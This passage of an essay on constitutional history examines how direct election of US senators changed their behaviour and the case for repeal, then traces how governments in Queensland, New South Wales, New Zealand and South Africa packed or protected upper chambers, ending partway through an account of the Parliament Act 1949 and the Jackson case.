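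Ratification took less than eleven months. Connecticut became the 36th of the 48 states to ratify on 8 April 1913, completing the required three-quarters, and the secretary of state declared the amendment adopted on 31 May. The vote was unanimous in 52 of the 72 legislative chambers that ratified it. Only 191 legislators in those 36 states voted against it, 152 of them in the lower houses of Vermont and Connecticut. Resistance was stronger in the South, partly because Congress had dropped the race rider, and only six of the thirteen states there ratified.

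### What the states kept and what their legislatures lost

The amendment kept two senators for each state, with six-year terms and one vote each. It did not change the Senate's formal powers or Article V's rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But "the state" in that rule now meant the people who lived there. The state government, which had been the Senate's actual constituency, no longer had a representative in Congress.

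State legislatures kept one small power, to let the governor appoint a temporary senator when a seat falls vacant, and some have used it for party advantage. In 2004 the Democratic legislature of Massachusetts took the power away from a Republican governor in case Senator John Kerry became president. It gave the power back in 2009, when the governor was a Democrat and Senator Edward Kennedy had died.

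Direct election affected the Senate's public standing, its use of its powers and the state legislatures' influence in different ways. The legislatures' influence over senators fell to almost nothing, although in many states it had already been shrinking for a decade. The Senate's standing probably rose. There were no opinion polls in 1913, but the Seventeenth Amendment removed the main grounds for calling the chamber unrepresentative. In a 2013 survey, 71 per cent of respondents preferred direct election, while 11 per cent wanted legislators to choose. The effect on how senators used their powers is harder to trace, and political scientists have tried several ways of measuring it.

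### What senators did differently

For decades scholars thought the Seventeenth Amendment had changed little. In 1955 the political scientist William Riker called it an anticlimax, since most states already had primaries that had the same effect. Gailmard and Jenkins (2009), in *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate*, disagreed and offered a theory of what changes to expect from it.

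Before the Seventeenth Amendment, voters chose state legislators, who chose senators. Legislators followed politics closely enough to hold senators tightly to their own standard, but that standard might differ from the voters'. After 1913 voters could apply their own standard, but they followed politics less closely. An earlier draft, Gailmard and Jenkins's *Agency Problems and Electoral Institutions* (2006), compares the old system to "a reliable shot that misses the bull's eye" and the new one to an erratic shot that sometimes hits. The theory predicts that after the amendment senators' votes should fit the views of their state's electorate better, and that two senators from the same state should differ more from each other because each has more freedom.

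The draft tests this with voting records from presidential election years between 1872 and 2004. It uses those records to score each senator from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and uses the Democratic share of the presidential vote to measure each state's political leaning. Before the amendment, states that leaned only slightly tended to have senators about as extreme as those of lopsided states. Afterwards, senators' positions shifted more gradually with the state's leaning, so moderate states were more likely to have moderate senators. The gap between a state's two senators also grew by a little over a quarter on average. The published study found no similar changes in the House, where the method of election had stayed the same.

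The evidence is stronger for the first prediction than for the second. Direct election made it easier for a state to elect one senator from each party, which explains part of the wider gap. When Gailmard and Jenkins controlled for split delegations, the estimated effect fell by about half and was of borderline statistical significance. They think the larger figure is right because the amendment helped to cause the splits. But a legislature with a Republican majority would elect two Republicans even if it watched neither of them closely. The wider gap therefore shows that senators became more varied, but it is weaker evidence that legislatures had once monitored them closely.

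Schiller and Stewart reach a gloomier conclusion, that the modern Senate responds to voters less than the old one did. They compared senators from the same ten states before the amendment and since 1993, and found that the average senator went from introducing 76 bills to 35 and from sitting on six committees to four. They admit that the Senate has since reduced the number of committees and that many of the early bills granted pensions or relief to individuals. Bill counts are also a poor guide to whether senators vote as their constituents would like, so the Gailmard and Jenkins measure is better for that purpose.

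Schiller and Stewart are more persuasive about what reformers failed to achieve. Party polarisation fell after 1913 but rose again from the late 1970s, and by 2012 it was as high as under the old system. They also estimate that candidates spent about $12.6 million per election, in 2012 dollars, when legislatures chose senators. That average comes from three races, two of them notorious for their cost, so it probably overstates typical spending. In 2012, candidates and groups raised and spent $1.168 billion on 33 seats, or about $35 million each. Direct election did not remove money from Senate contests, although the money now goes to persuading voters.

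In *The direct election of senators and the emergence of the modern presidency*, Gray, Jenkins and Potter (2020) provide the most direct evidence about how the Senate used its powers. They argue that state legislators and the party bosses behind them cared about tariffs and treaties, which affected business and state budgets, while most voters did not. A senator who answered to voters would therefore gain less from resisting the president on foreign policy.

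Gray and colleagues could test this because primaries spread gradually. At any time between about 1900 and 1913, some senators came from states with a direct primary and others did not, so they could compare the two groups on the same votes. From all recorded Senate votes on tariffs and treaties between 1877 and 1915, they selected those that would specifically widen or narrow the president's discretion, for example by letting him choose the members of a commission. This left 32 roll calls, 15 on tariffs and 17 on treaties, with 1,916 individual votes.

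Senators were about 25 percentage points more likely to favour presidential discretion after their state adopted a primary than before. Comparing states instead of individual senators gave 22 points. Because the figures are so close, Gray and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from sitting senators changing their behaviour, and little from new senators. As a placebo test, they examined similar votes in the House, which a state's Senate primary should not affect, and found no comparable relationship. Senators facing popular election were also less likely to seek seats on foreign policy committees.

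The finding is credible but imprecise. The 25-point estimate rests on 26 senators who cast 396 votes before and after the change, and its margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 47 points. The study uses one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only effects in the expected direction, but both estimates would also pass the stricter two-tailed test. The effect was concentrated among senators from the party opposed to the president. The only Democratic president in the votes studied was Grover Cleveland, who left office in 1897, so in the years when primaries spread, these senators were mostly Democrats becoming more willing to trust Republican presidents. It is unknown whether the pattern would hold with the parties reversed.

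If the estimate is right, the Senate lost some influence over foreign policy because its members had less reason to use their legal powers, which had not changed. The Senate still refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920, by which time every seat had come up for popular election. Its much larger recent losses to the presidency also have other causes.

Direct election also seems to have changed what senators did in public. In the published version of *Building a Record*, Carson, Madonna and colleagues (2025) studied every bill amendment that received a recorded vote in either house between 1905 and 1925. They argued that senators who faced voters had more reason to offer amendments, because amendments brought issues to the floor and put senators' positions on record. The results supported this.

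The 2012 draft gives an example of the earlier habits. In July 1911 Senator James Reed of Missouri proposed a limit on campaign spending. His colleagues rejected it, and he could not find enough senators to demand a recorded vote. They accepted a revised version by a voice vote, which left no list of who had supported it. A century later, senators considering a law against insider trading by members of Congress voted on 18 amendments and adopted four. Congress changed in many other ways between 1911 and 2012, so the contrast illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it. The 1905–25 data are a better test because they cover the years around the reform and include the House, whose elections did not change.

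Senators have also filibustered, or blocked bills by prolonging debate, more often since 1913. Schiller and Stewart find no evidence that direct election led to the 1917 rule that allows the Senate to end a debate. Together, the studies suggest that senators became more visible at home and more willing to defer on foreign affairs, though the amendment itself did not change the Senate's legal powers.

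### Did the states lose their protection?

Advocates of repeal, whose case York sets out in detail, say that the amendment removed the states' main defence against the federal government. The federal government can limit the states by overriding their laws, ordering them to carry out federal policy, or attaching conditions to grants. In 1984, for instance, Congress threatened to withhold 10 per cent of highway money from any state that kept its drinking age below 21, and every state eventually complied. Advocates of repeal argue that senators who depended on state legislatures would have refused to pass such laws. Senator Ted Cruz has made the argument by analogy, saying that he would be much less likely to steal a television from somebody with the power to fire him.

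Todd Zywicki, the best-known academic supporter of this view, argues in *Ramifications of Repealing the 17th Amendment* (Zywicki and Somin 2011) that the federal government used to expand in a crisis and then quickly shrink, but now keeps much of what it gains. The Supreme Court may have made the states' loss worse when it held in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) that states should look mainly to the federal political process to protect their interests. The Court acknowledged that the Seventeenth Amendment had changed that process but did not think this altered the principle. Some later decisions gave the states more protection in court.

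One reply is that legislatures had little control over senators to lose. More than two-thirds of state legislators served only one term, usually of two years, so most of those who had elected a senator were gone when he sought another six-year term. State party leaders stayed longer and knew whether he had been loyal. Senators therefore had a strong reason to please the party, whose interests were not necessarily those of the state government. A Republican senator could keep his seat by voting with Republicans in Washington, even on a bill that took power from his state.

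Another common reply, that the amendment only wrote down what most states already did, is true of the text but does not settle the argument. If primaries had already weakened the legislatures' hold on senators, the loss came a few years before 1913, which is exactly when Gray and colleagues found their effect.

Advocates of repealing the Seventeenth Amendment have more difficulty showing what the legislatures would have asked their senators to do. State governments get nearly a third of their money from federal grants, and the law professor Ilya Somin points out that senators chosen by legislators would have even stronger reasons to seek more. Some states with high taxes and strict regulations also welcome national standards, because they lose business to neighbours that are not bound by the same rules. Party loyalty matters too. Democratic governors supported President Obama's limits on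 carbon emissions even though the limits reduced the states' freedom to set their own rules. York, who sympathises with the aims of repeal, concludes that legislatures would probably have blocked mandates that cost them money and removed conditions from grants, but would have kept the grants.

The timing also fits poorly with the claim that direct election caused federal power to grow. York dates the fastest growth to about fifty years after the Seventeenth Amendment. The Sixteenth Amendment, which allowed a federal income tax, also took effect in 1913 and gave Congress the means to pay for that growth. Supporters of the claim can answer that direct election was a precondition and that its effects took time to appear. That is possible, but none of the studies of senators' behaviour measures federal encroachment on the states, so the claim rests on reasoning about incentives.

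Schiller and Stewart describe a test case that opponents of the amendment have put forward. Twenty-six states went on record against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and their 52 senators would have been enough to defeat it. But legislatures would have chosen those senators at different times over the previous six years, when many of the legislators who later opposed the law might not have been in office. The opposition also followed party lines, so it is poor evidence that the states objected as states.

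The legislators of 1913 do not seem to have thought they were giving up a safeguard. Rossum says the country abandoned it "inattentively" because nobody explored the consequences for federalism. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The True History of the Seventeenth Amendment* emphasises that the states were instrumental in getting the amendment approved and ratified. Legislatures had petitioned for the change for two decades and had given up their discretion through primaries and pledges, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Schleicher argues, more plausibly, that state politicians knew they were losing the choice of senators but valued their independence from national politics more.

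The strong case for repeal, which holds that the amendment caused the federal government to grow, therefore has little support. It is plausible, more narrowly, that the legislatures lost a means of resisting orders that would cost them money, though they had seldom had firm control of it.

Repealing the 17th Amendment would be difficult because 38 states would have to ratify the change, and by 2018 only Utah's legislature had passed a resolution in favour. Repeal might also change very little. Akhil Amar, a legal scholar who once suggested repeal in a footnote, wrote in Cato Unbound's *Notes on the 17th Amendment and States’ Rights* (2005) that states could return to the primaries and advisory votes they had used before 1913. Preventing this would require another amendment forbidding legislatures from letting voters decide. If legislators did take the choice back, Schleicher expects that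 state elections would again become contests for the Senate and legislatures would act much like electoral colleges.

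## Chambers packed, abolished or saved, 1917 to 1978

The peers gave way in 1911 when ministers threatened to create hundreds of new ones. Over the next half-century, governments in Queensland, New South Wales, New Zealand and South Africa carried out similar threats by filling the upper chamber with supporters, which Australians called swamping. They aimed to abolish the chamber or remove a right that its votes protected. Three of the four succeeded. The New South Wales government gained control of both houses but still could not abolish the upper one, because a 1929 law had given voters the final decision.

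### Queensland votes no, and the council goes anyway

In Queensland, a British colony that became an Australian state in 1901, the governor appointed members of the Legislative Council for life on behalf of the Crown, with no legal limit on their number. Under the 1867 constitution, a bill to change how members were chosen needed the votes of two-thirds of all councillors, but an ordinary majority could repeal that rule. Parliament did so in 1908, and at one stage the repeal passed the council by only two votes. Loveland (2023), in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*, shows that New South Wales had removed similar rules in the same way in 1857, and Queensland another in 1871. The sponsor of the 1871 repeal called the failure to protect the rule a "singular omission".

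William Kidston, the premier in 1908, wanted to remove the rule so that he could introduce a procedure for overriding the council. If the council failed to pass a bill in two consecutive sessions, the government could now put it to a referendum, where a simple majority was enough to pass it. Kidston expected to use the procedure rarely, because he thought councillors would rather give way than lose in public.

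In 1915, Labor won 45 of the 72 seats in the lower house, the Assembly, but it had only three members in the council, by the Queensland Parliament's count. The council rejected a bill to abolish it that year and again in 1916, so the premier, T. J. Ryan, called a referendum. William Taylor, a councillor since 1886, and two others sued to stop it. They argued, among other things, that a substitute lawmaking process could not abolish the legislature that created it. The state's Supreme Court agreed, but the High Court of Australia unanimously reversed the decision.

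Ryan won in court but lost the referendum on 5 May 1917, when Queenslanders rejected abolition by 179,105 votes to 116,196, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of the Legislative Council* (2022). A federal election on the same day distracted voters, and people who opposed the council had to vote "for" a bill with the council's name in the title. But confusion alone probably does not explain the result. For it to have changed the outcome, more than one voter in ten would have had to vote against abolition by mistake, even if nobody had made the opposite mistake.

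The government then turned to appointments. The governor added 13 Labor members in 1918 and three more in 1919, but the council still rejected abolition in both years, and the governor refused to appoint any more. When he retired in early 1920, William Lennon, the Labor Speaker of the Assembly, held his powers until a successor arrived. On 19 February Lennon appointed 14 more Labor councillors, whom the press called the "suicide squad". They gave the party its first majority in the council.

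Ryan's successor, Edward Theodore, made abolition a central issue in the 1920 election and won 39 of the 72 seats. He argued that the result made a second referendum unnecessary. The council approved the abolition bill by 28 votes to 10 on 26 October 1921 and met for the last time the next day. Opponents petitioned London, but Winston Churchill, then Colonial Secretary, treated abolition as a local matter, and the bill received royal assent in March 1922.

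Theodore told the Assembly that an upper chamber was useless if it agreed with the lower house and harmful if it obstructed it. Coakley (2014), in *The Strange Revival of Bicameralism*, finds the same dilemma in a remark attributed to the Abbé Sieyès during the French Revolution. Queensland's council had come to agree with the Assembly only because the government had packed it.

Labor won more seats in 1923, from which Loveland infers that voters did not think a referendum was the only legitimate way to change the constitution. That seems fair, but an election covers many issues at once. The only direct evidence of what Queenslanders thought about abolition is the 1917 referendum, in which a majority voted against it.

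### New South Wales gives voters the last word

Like Queensland's, the Legislative Council of New South Wales was vulnerable because its members served for life and there was no limit on their number. Jack Lang's Labor government came to power in 1925, and that December the governor appointed 25 new members to vote to abolish the council. The abolition bill failed because two Labor councillors voted against it and five stayed away, according to the NSW Parliament's *History of the Legislative Council*. In 1926 Lang asked for ten more members, and the governor refused. Labor lost the next election.

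The new conservative premier, Thomas Bavin, expected Lang to return and try again. Sir John Peden, a law professor who was also president of the council, did most of the drafting of a new section 7A for the state's constitution. The NSW Parliament's *Constitution (Legislative Council) Amendment Act* (1929) laid down these steps:

1. A bill to abolish the council, or to alter its constitution or powers, must first pass both houses.
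2. At least two months later, the bill goes to a referendum of everyone entitled to vote for the Assembly.
3. The governor can receive the bill for royal assent only if a majority of those voting approve it.
4. The same steps apply to any bill to repeal or amend section 7A itself.

The fourth step is the double entrenchment that the earlier two-thirds rules had lacked.

Bavin's own ministers told parliament that the law would not bind a later majority. His attorney-general quoted A. V. Dicey, the leading authority on the British constitution, who had written that parliaments always failed when they tried to bind their successors. Lang called the bill "so much waste paper". Labor also complained that Bavin wanted to require a referendum to abolish the council but would not hold one on section 7A itself. Bavin replied that voters had already approved the idea by electing his party in 1927.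 This was a weak answer, because section 7A was meant to stop a government from abolishing the council merely because it had won an election.

Lang won 55 of the 90 Assembly seats in 1930. His government introduced one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the council, and the opposition let both through the upper chamber so that the courts could test the 1929 law. Arthur Trethowan, a councillor, then asked the state's Supreme Court to stop the bills from going to the governor without a referendum. The first defendant was Peden, whose duty as the council's president was to present the bills to the governor.

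### Why the courts enforced section 7A

The Supreme Court ruled for Trethowan by four judges to one in December 1930, and the High Court of Australia upheld the ruling by three to two in March 1931. Lang's government appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the final court for such cases, and lost again.

The reasoning depended on a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, which stood above the laws of the state. Section 5 gave a legislature like that of New South Wales full power to make laws about its own "constitution, powers, and procedure". It added a condition that the legislature must pass such laws in whatever "manner and form" any law then in force required. The argument in the Privy Council's *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) then went as follows:

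- Section 7A was itself a law about the legislature's constitution, powers and procedure, so the parliament of 1929 had the power to pass it.
- Once passed, it was a law in force, and it required a referendum for certain bills.
- A bill to repeal section 7A was also a law about the legislature's constitution and powers, so the condition applied to it.
- Without a referendum, the repeal would not be a valid Act even if the governor signed it, and it was unlawful even to present it to him.

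The government's lawyers argued that a parliament could not bind its successors, and that a condition could not take away a power granted by the same section. The Privy Council said that the section was not divided into "watertight compartments" and that the condition qualified the power.

The two dissenting judges in the High Court seem to have accepted that a parliament could require special majorities in its own houses. But voters in a referendum cannot debate or amend a bill, so in the judges' view a referendum was not a manner or form of legislating. The majority found nothing in the wording of the 1865 Act that limited it to events inside parliament. Justice Owen Dixon thought the wider reading was more natural, and Loveland suggests that familiarity with referendums helped, since Australians had been voting on amendments to their national constitution for a generation.

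The case did not establish that every parliament can bind its successors. The chief justice of the Supreme Court said that theories of British parliamentary sovereignty did not help decide the case, because New South Wales had a subordinate legislature whose powers came from British statutes. Queensland's legislature worked under the same 1865 Act, so it could also have protected its council this way before 1920, but it did not.

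Section 7A also did not change the power to appoint members. While the case was still in the courts, Lang secured another 25 appointments and gained control of both houses, which let him pass his ordinary bills but not abolish the council. By 1933 the council had 122 members, against 67 in 1901, and Labor governments had nominated 70 of them.

The governor dismissed Lang in 1932, and a conservative government then used the referendum procedure to reform the council. Voters narrowly agreed in 1933 to replace the appointed members with 60 elected by members of both houses for twelve-year terms. Because the number was fixed, governments could no longer swamp the council with new members.

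The conservatives also added a deadlock rule that let the Assembly take a bill to referendum if the council persistently refused it, so a hostile council could no longer stop an abolition bill on its own. Labor used this procedure in 1960, and the High Court refused by six to one to hear a challenge, the N.Z. Press Association reported. Abolition was rejected by 57.6 per cent of voters in 1961.

Neville Wran's Labor government then proposed direct election of the council, which the party had tried to abolish under Lang half a century earlier. Voters approved the change, as section 7A required, and the first popular election took place in 1978. The council was to have 45 members, chosen by proportional representation across the whole state. It has been much harder for governments to control than the unelected chamber was, and no government has had a majority there since 1988.

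### New Zealand appoints its own suicide squad

New Zealand's Legislative Council was limited to 15 members in 1855 and 20 in 1861, but the colony dropped the limit in 1862, according to Te Ara (2009), the national encyclopaedia. The council saw the danger and passed a bill in 1866 to fix its membership at 38. The House of Representatives dropped that bill, and dropped a similar one in 1868.

Members of New Zealand's Legislative Council sat for life until the New Zealand Parliament's *Legislative Council Act 1891* gave new members seven-year terms that the government could renew. The act let the governor summon "such persons as he shall think fit". These changes gave a party that held office for long firmer control of the council. Labour governed from 1935 to 1949, long enough for two full council terms, so by the end every councillor owed his seat to appointment or reappointment by a Labour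 government. In the late 1940s, 22 of the 37 members were miners, dock workers, union secretaries or former Labour officials, and nine were defeated Labour MPs, according to the opposition leader, Sidney Holland. Kumarasingham (2010), in *Unicameralism*, finds that the council amended only about 9 per cent of the lower house's bills between 1936 and 1950.

Holland's National Party was conservative, but it attacked the council as a waste of money and introduced an abolition bill in 1947. The Labour prime minister, Peter Fraser, replied that New Zealand could not legally abolish the council until it had adopted the Statute of Westminster, the 1931 British law that gave the dominions full legislative independence. New Zealand adopted it that November, mainly as a tactic in this dispute. Neither leader wanted a referendum. Kumarasingham thinks a referendum would probably not have led to abolition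 and might have strengthened the case for a reformed upper chamber.

National won the 1949 election on a promise to abolish the council and then "examine the possible alternatives". In cabinet, Ronald Algie argued for settling the design of a new chamber first, but the majority preferred to abolish the old one at once. Holland then chose the new councillors and wrote to them that it would "of course, be a condition of appointment" that they supported government policy, including abolition. He appointed 25 members and later four more. According to NZHistory, the government's history site, these 29 brought the council to 53, so only 24 had sat there before.

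The council approved its own abolition by 26 votes to 16 in August 1950. If the 16 opponents were all existing members, which seems likely, they were two-thirds of the old council, and Holland could not have won without the new appointments. A Labour member suggested a secret ballot because he doubted the new councillors' commitment to abolition. The government had made abolition easier for them to accept with free first-class travel for life and £300 a year for the rest of their terms.

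New Zealand's *Legislative Council Abolition Act 1950* took effect on 1 January 1951, and no replacement chamber followed. During the debate, Prime Minister Sidney Holland had told the House that his government could extend its own life by ten years. "No one can stop us if we make up our minds," he said. In Britain, the Parliament Act 1911 had left the Lords an absolute veto over bills to extend the life of a parliament.

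The shorter terms made the council easier to capture, but the lack of a limit on its size allowed abolition in a single year. Ten vacancies had arisen by March 1950, too few for new appointees to outvote Labour's remaining members. Even if members had served for life, Holland could have appointed as many people as he needed. If the House had accepted the limit of 38 members in the 1860s, he would have had to wait for more Labour terms to run out.

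### South Africa changes the Senate to win a two-thirds vote

The South African government wanted to use its upper chamber to remove a right that the constitution protected. The constitution was a British statute, the South Africa Act 1909, which let parliament make most laws by simple majorities in each house. Under section 35, however, a law that took away anyone's vote on grounds of race needed the support of two-thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together. Section 152 applied the same rule to any change to section 35 or to section 152 itself. Loveland traces this double entrenchment to John Merriman, premier of the Cape Colony, where some men who were not white already had the vote.

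After 1948 the National Party set about separating the races by law. In 1951 parliament moved Coloured voters in the Cape ("Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed descent) from the common electoral roll to a separate one. The government passed the law by simple majorities in the two houses, sitting separately. It argued that the Statute of Westminster had freed parliament from the restrictions in a British Act.

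The Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously rejected this in March 1952 in *Harris and Others v. Minister of the Interior and Another* (1952). South Africa had become independent of the British Parliament, but its own parliament could still act for this purpose only with both houses sitting together, as the South Africa Act provided. The government then passed an ordinary law that made parliament a court with the power to overrule the judges. The Appellate Division struck that law down on 13 November because the new court was still parliament under another name. A German law journal's report, *Der Verfassungsstreit in der Südafrikanischen Union um das Wahlgesetz von 1951* (1953), described the dispute as provisionally over.

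Joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 fell short of a two-thirds majority. Until 1955 each of the four provinces elected eight senators by proportional representation through its MPs and provincial councillors, so the opposition won a share in most provinces. The Senate Act of that year gave the larger provinces more seats and let the majority party in each province take all of that province's seats. It also increased the number of senators whom the government nominated.

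| | Assembly | Senate | Both houses | Two-thirds | Government votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Senate Act | 159 | 48 | 207 | 138 | 94 + 30 = 124 |
| After the Senate Act | 159 | 89 | 248 | 166 | 94 + 77 = 171 |

The new method of selection mattered as much as the new seats. If the government had only added 41 loyal senators to the old 48, it would have had 165 votes, one short of what it needed. The winner-takes-all rule cut the opposition from 18 senators to 12 and gave the government five votes more than it needed.

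The Senate Act, which enlarged the chamber, needed only simple majorities because nothing in section 152 covered how the Senate was chosen. Press' *Senate Bill Passed* (1955) reported that the old Senate passed it by 24 votes to 15, to cries of "shame" from the opposition. The opposition had also worried that the National Party would keep control of the Senate after losing an election. *South African Senate Bill*, another newspaper report, describes the interior minister's response, an amendment that reduced the Senate's power by allowing bills it had rejected to become law without its consent.

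In 1956 a joint sitting of the enlarged parliament passed a constitutional amendment with the required two-thirds majority. The amendment revived the 1951 law, removed the special protection for Coloured voters and barred the courts from testing the validity of most Acts of Parliament.

### Collins and the dissent

The challengers in *Collins v Minister of the Interior* argued that the Senate Act and the 1956 amendment were parts of a single scheme to evade section 152. The Appellate Division rejected this by ten judges to one. Chief Justice Albert Centlivres, who had written the 1952 judgment against the government, wrote for the majority.

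He considered the two laws separately. The South Africa Act explicitly allowed parliament to reconstitute the Senate after its first ten years without a special majority, so the Senate Act was valid. The 1956 amendment was also valid, because two-thirds of all the members of both houses, as the law then defined them, had voted for it. If parliament had the power to pass each law, judges could not strike them down because of parliament's motives, and two lawful steps did not become unlawful when taken together.

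Justice Oliver Schreiner, the dissenter, reasoned that the two-thirds rule existed to stop a government with an ordinary majority from removing these voting rights alone. The rule protected nobody if that government could first use its ordinary majority to create as many loyal senators as it needed. He concluded that a Senate put together to supply the missing votes was not a "House of Parliament" within the meaning of section 152.

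Schreiner's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but it is harder to apply. Almost any government that reforms an upper chamber hopes to gain from it, so judges would have to decide when that hope had become the only purpose. This case was about as clear as such cases get, because the government had tried three other routes and needed a specific number of votes. The majority judges' approach was more predictable, but it let a simple majority of parliament remove, in two steps, a guarantee that had been protected by a two-thirds requirement.

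The government had also enlarged the court. A 1955 law required eleven judges to hear such cases, and ministers appointed five new ones. This does not explain the result, because even if all five sided with the government, the other six supported it by five to one.

Coloured voters in the Cape lost their place on the common roll. The Senate that had made this possible had little else to do. *The Senate Farce*, an article in the anti-apartheid magazine *Africa South*, described one senator whose only contribution to a whole session was a speech of about 600 words, and calculated that he had earned £3 a word.

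### What separated the saved chamber from the others

| | What the law required | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | Consent of a council with no limit on its size | Labor had 3 members in 1915 and gained 30 by 1920 | Council approved its own abolition, 28 to 10 |
| New Zealand | Consent of a council with no limit on its size | 24 members, then 53 | Council approved its own abolition, 26 to 16 |
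| South Africa | Two-thirds of both houses together to remove the voting right, but a simple majority to change the Senate | 48 senators, then 89 | Coloured voters lost the common roll |
| New South Wales | Both houses and a referendum, from 1929 | 67 members in 1901, then 122 | Council survived, with direct election from 1978 |

In the first three cases, the government could appoint the people whose votes it needed or change how they were selected. A chamber's right to refuse its own abolition gives it little protection if ministers choose its members. In New South Wales, from 1929, abolition also required the voters' consent.

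Holding a referendum seems to have made it harder to abolish an upper chamber. Voters in Queensland rejected abolition in 1917, and those in New South Wales did so in 1961, although Labor did well in general elections soon after each vote. People were evidently less willing to vote for abolition itself than to elect a party that promised it. In New Zealand, both party leaders avoided putting the question to voters.

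Double entrenchment was necessary but not enough. South Africa had it twenty years before New South Wales, and the courts enforced it in 1952. It protected the voting right and the two-thirds rule, but not the composition of the houses that would vote. In New South Wales, section 7A protected the council's "constitution or powers" as well as its existence, but the council could still be swamped with new members until its membership was fixed in 1933.

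Governors were a less reliable safeguard. One refused Ryan's government more members in 1919 and another refused Lang in 1926, but each refusal lasted only until someone else held the office or the political circumstances changed, and Lang eventually got his 25 extra members.

Luck also helped the council in New South Wales. If the two Labor rebels and five absentees of 1926 had voted with their party, there might have been no council left for Bavin to protect. In Queensland, no friendly government came to power in time to protect the council, because Labor held office from 1915 until after it had abolished it. The danger can seem remote once a friendly government is in power, but Bavin acted mainly because Lang had tried to abolish the council so recently and Queensland had shown that abolition was possible.

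Queensland's Labor government also protected its abolition of the council by passing a law in 1934 that forbids restoring the chamber without a referendum. Loveland points out that Labor had borrowed Peden's device, which conservatives had invented to save an upper chamber.

Denmark and Sweden abolished their upper chambers without packing them. Denmark did so in 1953 through a new constitution that voters approved in a referendum, so a referendum rule like section 7A would not have saved its chamber. In Sweden the main parties negotiated the change, and the old upper chamber sat for the last time in 1970. Coakley dates the Swedish abolition to 1969, when parliament took its final vote on it.

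## The 1911 Act is used to tighten itself, 1947 to 2026

In New South Wales, section 7A protected the upper chamber because it covered its own repeal, but the Parliament Act 1911 has no such clause. In 1949 Clement Attlee's Labour government used the Act's procedure to halve the delay it allowed the Lords.

### The 1949 Act

Labour won the 1945 election after saying it would not let the Lords thwart the will of the people, although it did not ask voters for a mandate to reform or abolish them. Between 1945 and 1947 the Conservative majority in the Lords rejected none of the nationalisation bills and gave up any amendment that the Commons refused. But the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005) explains that ministers were preparing to nationalise iron and steel, for which they had no mandate, and the Lords seemed likely to reject that bill.

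The Parliament Bill of 1947 was meant to get the steel bill through. It cut the number of sessions in which the Commons had to pass a bill from three to two, and the minimum time between the second reading in the first session and the final Commons vote from two years to one. Attlee called this "a wise precautionary measure". According to UK Parliament's *Parliament Bill 1949*, Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, interrupted to call it an act of socialist aggression, and Attlee replied that Churchill had belonged to the government that passed the first Act.

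The party leaders looked for a compromise in February and April 1948. The Conservatives would accept no less than 12 months from the day the Commons passed a bill. Labour offered nine months from that day or a year from second reading, whichever was longer. They were only three months apart, but they disagreed about what the delay was for. Labour thought it should give the Commons time to reconsider the Lords' amendments, while the Conservatives wanted it to be long enough for voters to hear about the dispute and make up their minds. The talks failed, and the Lords rejected the bill three times.

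| Session | Commons second reading | Commons passes the bill | Lords reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 11 November 1947 | 10 December 1947 | 8 June 1948 |
| September–October 1948 | 20 September 1948 | 21 September 1948 | 23 September 1948 |
| 1948–49 | 31 October 1949 | 14 November 1949 | 29 November 1949 |

The second session was held only for this bill. It lasted six weeks, just long enough to give the Lords the month that the 1911 Act required. The two-year period ended on 11 November 1949, the Commons passed the bill for the third time three days later, and it became law on 16 December.

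Ministers had written the new Act to cover bills already before Parliament, so they could have used it for iron and steel. They did not need to, because the Lords let the steel bill through in return for a promise that the government would not appoint the new steel corporation until after the next general election. The peers lost half of their delaying power, but they got an election before steel changed hands, which is roughly what the Conservatives had said the power was for.

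### Why the delay is about 13 months

The shortest possible delay is 13 months, according to the Hansard Society. The Commons cannot usefully pass a bill for the second time until a year after its second reading in the first session, and the bill must then reach the Lords at least a month before the second session ends. Under the original rule the minimum was 25 months, and the Parliament Bill itself took 25 months and five days.

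The Lords can delay a bill by less than 13 months, because the period starts when the Commons votes on the principle of the bill, before the Lords have seen it. If the Commons then takes six months over the details, the Lords can add only about seven. In 2000 a royal commission on the House of Lords, chaired by Lord Wakeham, described the power as one to delay bills "by a few months".

But the delay can be much longer than 13 months when a session is long, because the second attempt cannot begin until that session ends. Governments decide when sessions end, so they partly control the length of the delay.

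The 1949 Act gave governments about one more year, late in a Parliament, in which they could threaten to override the Lords. A bill can now become law without the Lords 13 months after its first second reading. In a Parliament that runs its full 60 months, that reading must take place by month 47 for the bill to become law before the election. Under the 1911 rule, the limit was month 35. Attlee needed the extra year for his steel bill. His Parliament had to end by the summer of 1950, so under the old rule a bill that started in the autumn of 1948 could not have become law in time without the Lords' consent.

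The two sessions can fall on either side of an election, but the new Commons must pass the same bill, and after a change of government it usually will not. Most elections come before the last possible date, so a cautious government would start before month 47.

In 2002 the Lords gave a second reading to a bill by Lord Renton of Mount Harry. Once voters had begun to elect members of the Lords, it would have restored the two-year delay for bills introduced in the first two sessions of a Parliament and kept the one-year delay for bills introduced later. The bill went no further.

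### The hunting case

For decades some constitutional lawyers doubted that the 1949 Act was valid. William Wade raised the problem in 1955, and others developed it. The question reached the courts after the Hunting Act 2004, which made it an offence to hunt wild mammals with dogs except in limited circumstances. The Commons had passed that Act without the Lords' consent, using the timetable set by the 1949 Act. John Jackson, chairman of the Countryside Alliance, and other supporters of hunting asked the courts to declare that neither Act was law.

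The highest court at the time was a committee of judges who sat in the House of Lords, so nine members of the chamber decided how far the Commons could go without it. Their judgment, House of Lords' *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)* (2005), sets out the challengers' argument, which ran roughly like this:

1. A full Act of Parliament needs the consent of the monarch, the Lords and the Commons. In 1911 all three agreed to let the monarch and the Commons make law alone, under conditions. Laws made that way owe their force to the 1911 Act, so they are delegated legislation, like regulations that a minister makes under a statute.
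2. A body with delegated power cannot enlarge that power unless the Act that granted it expressly says so.
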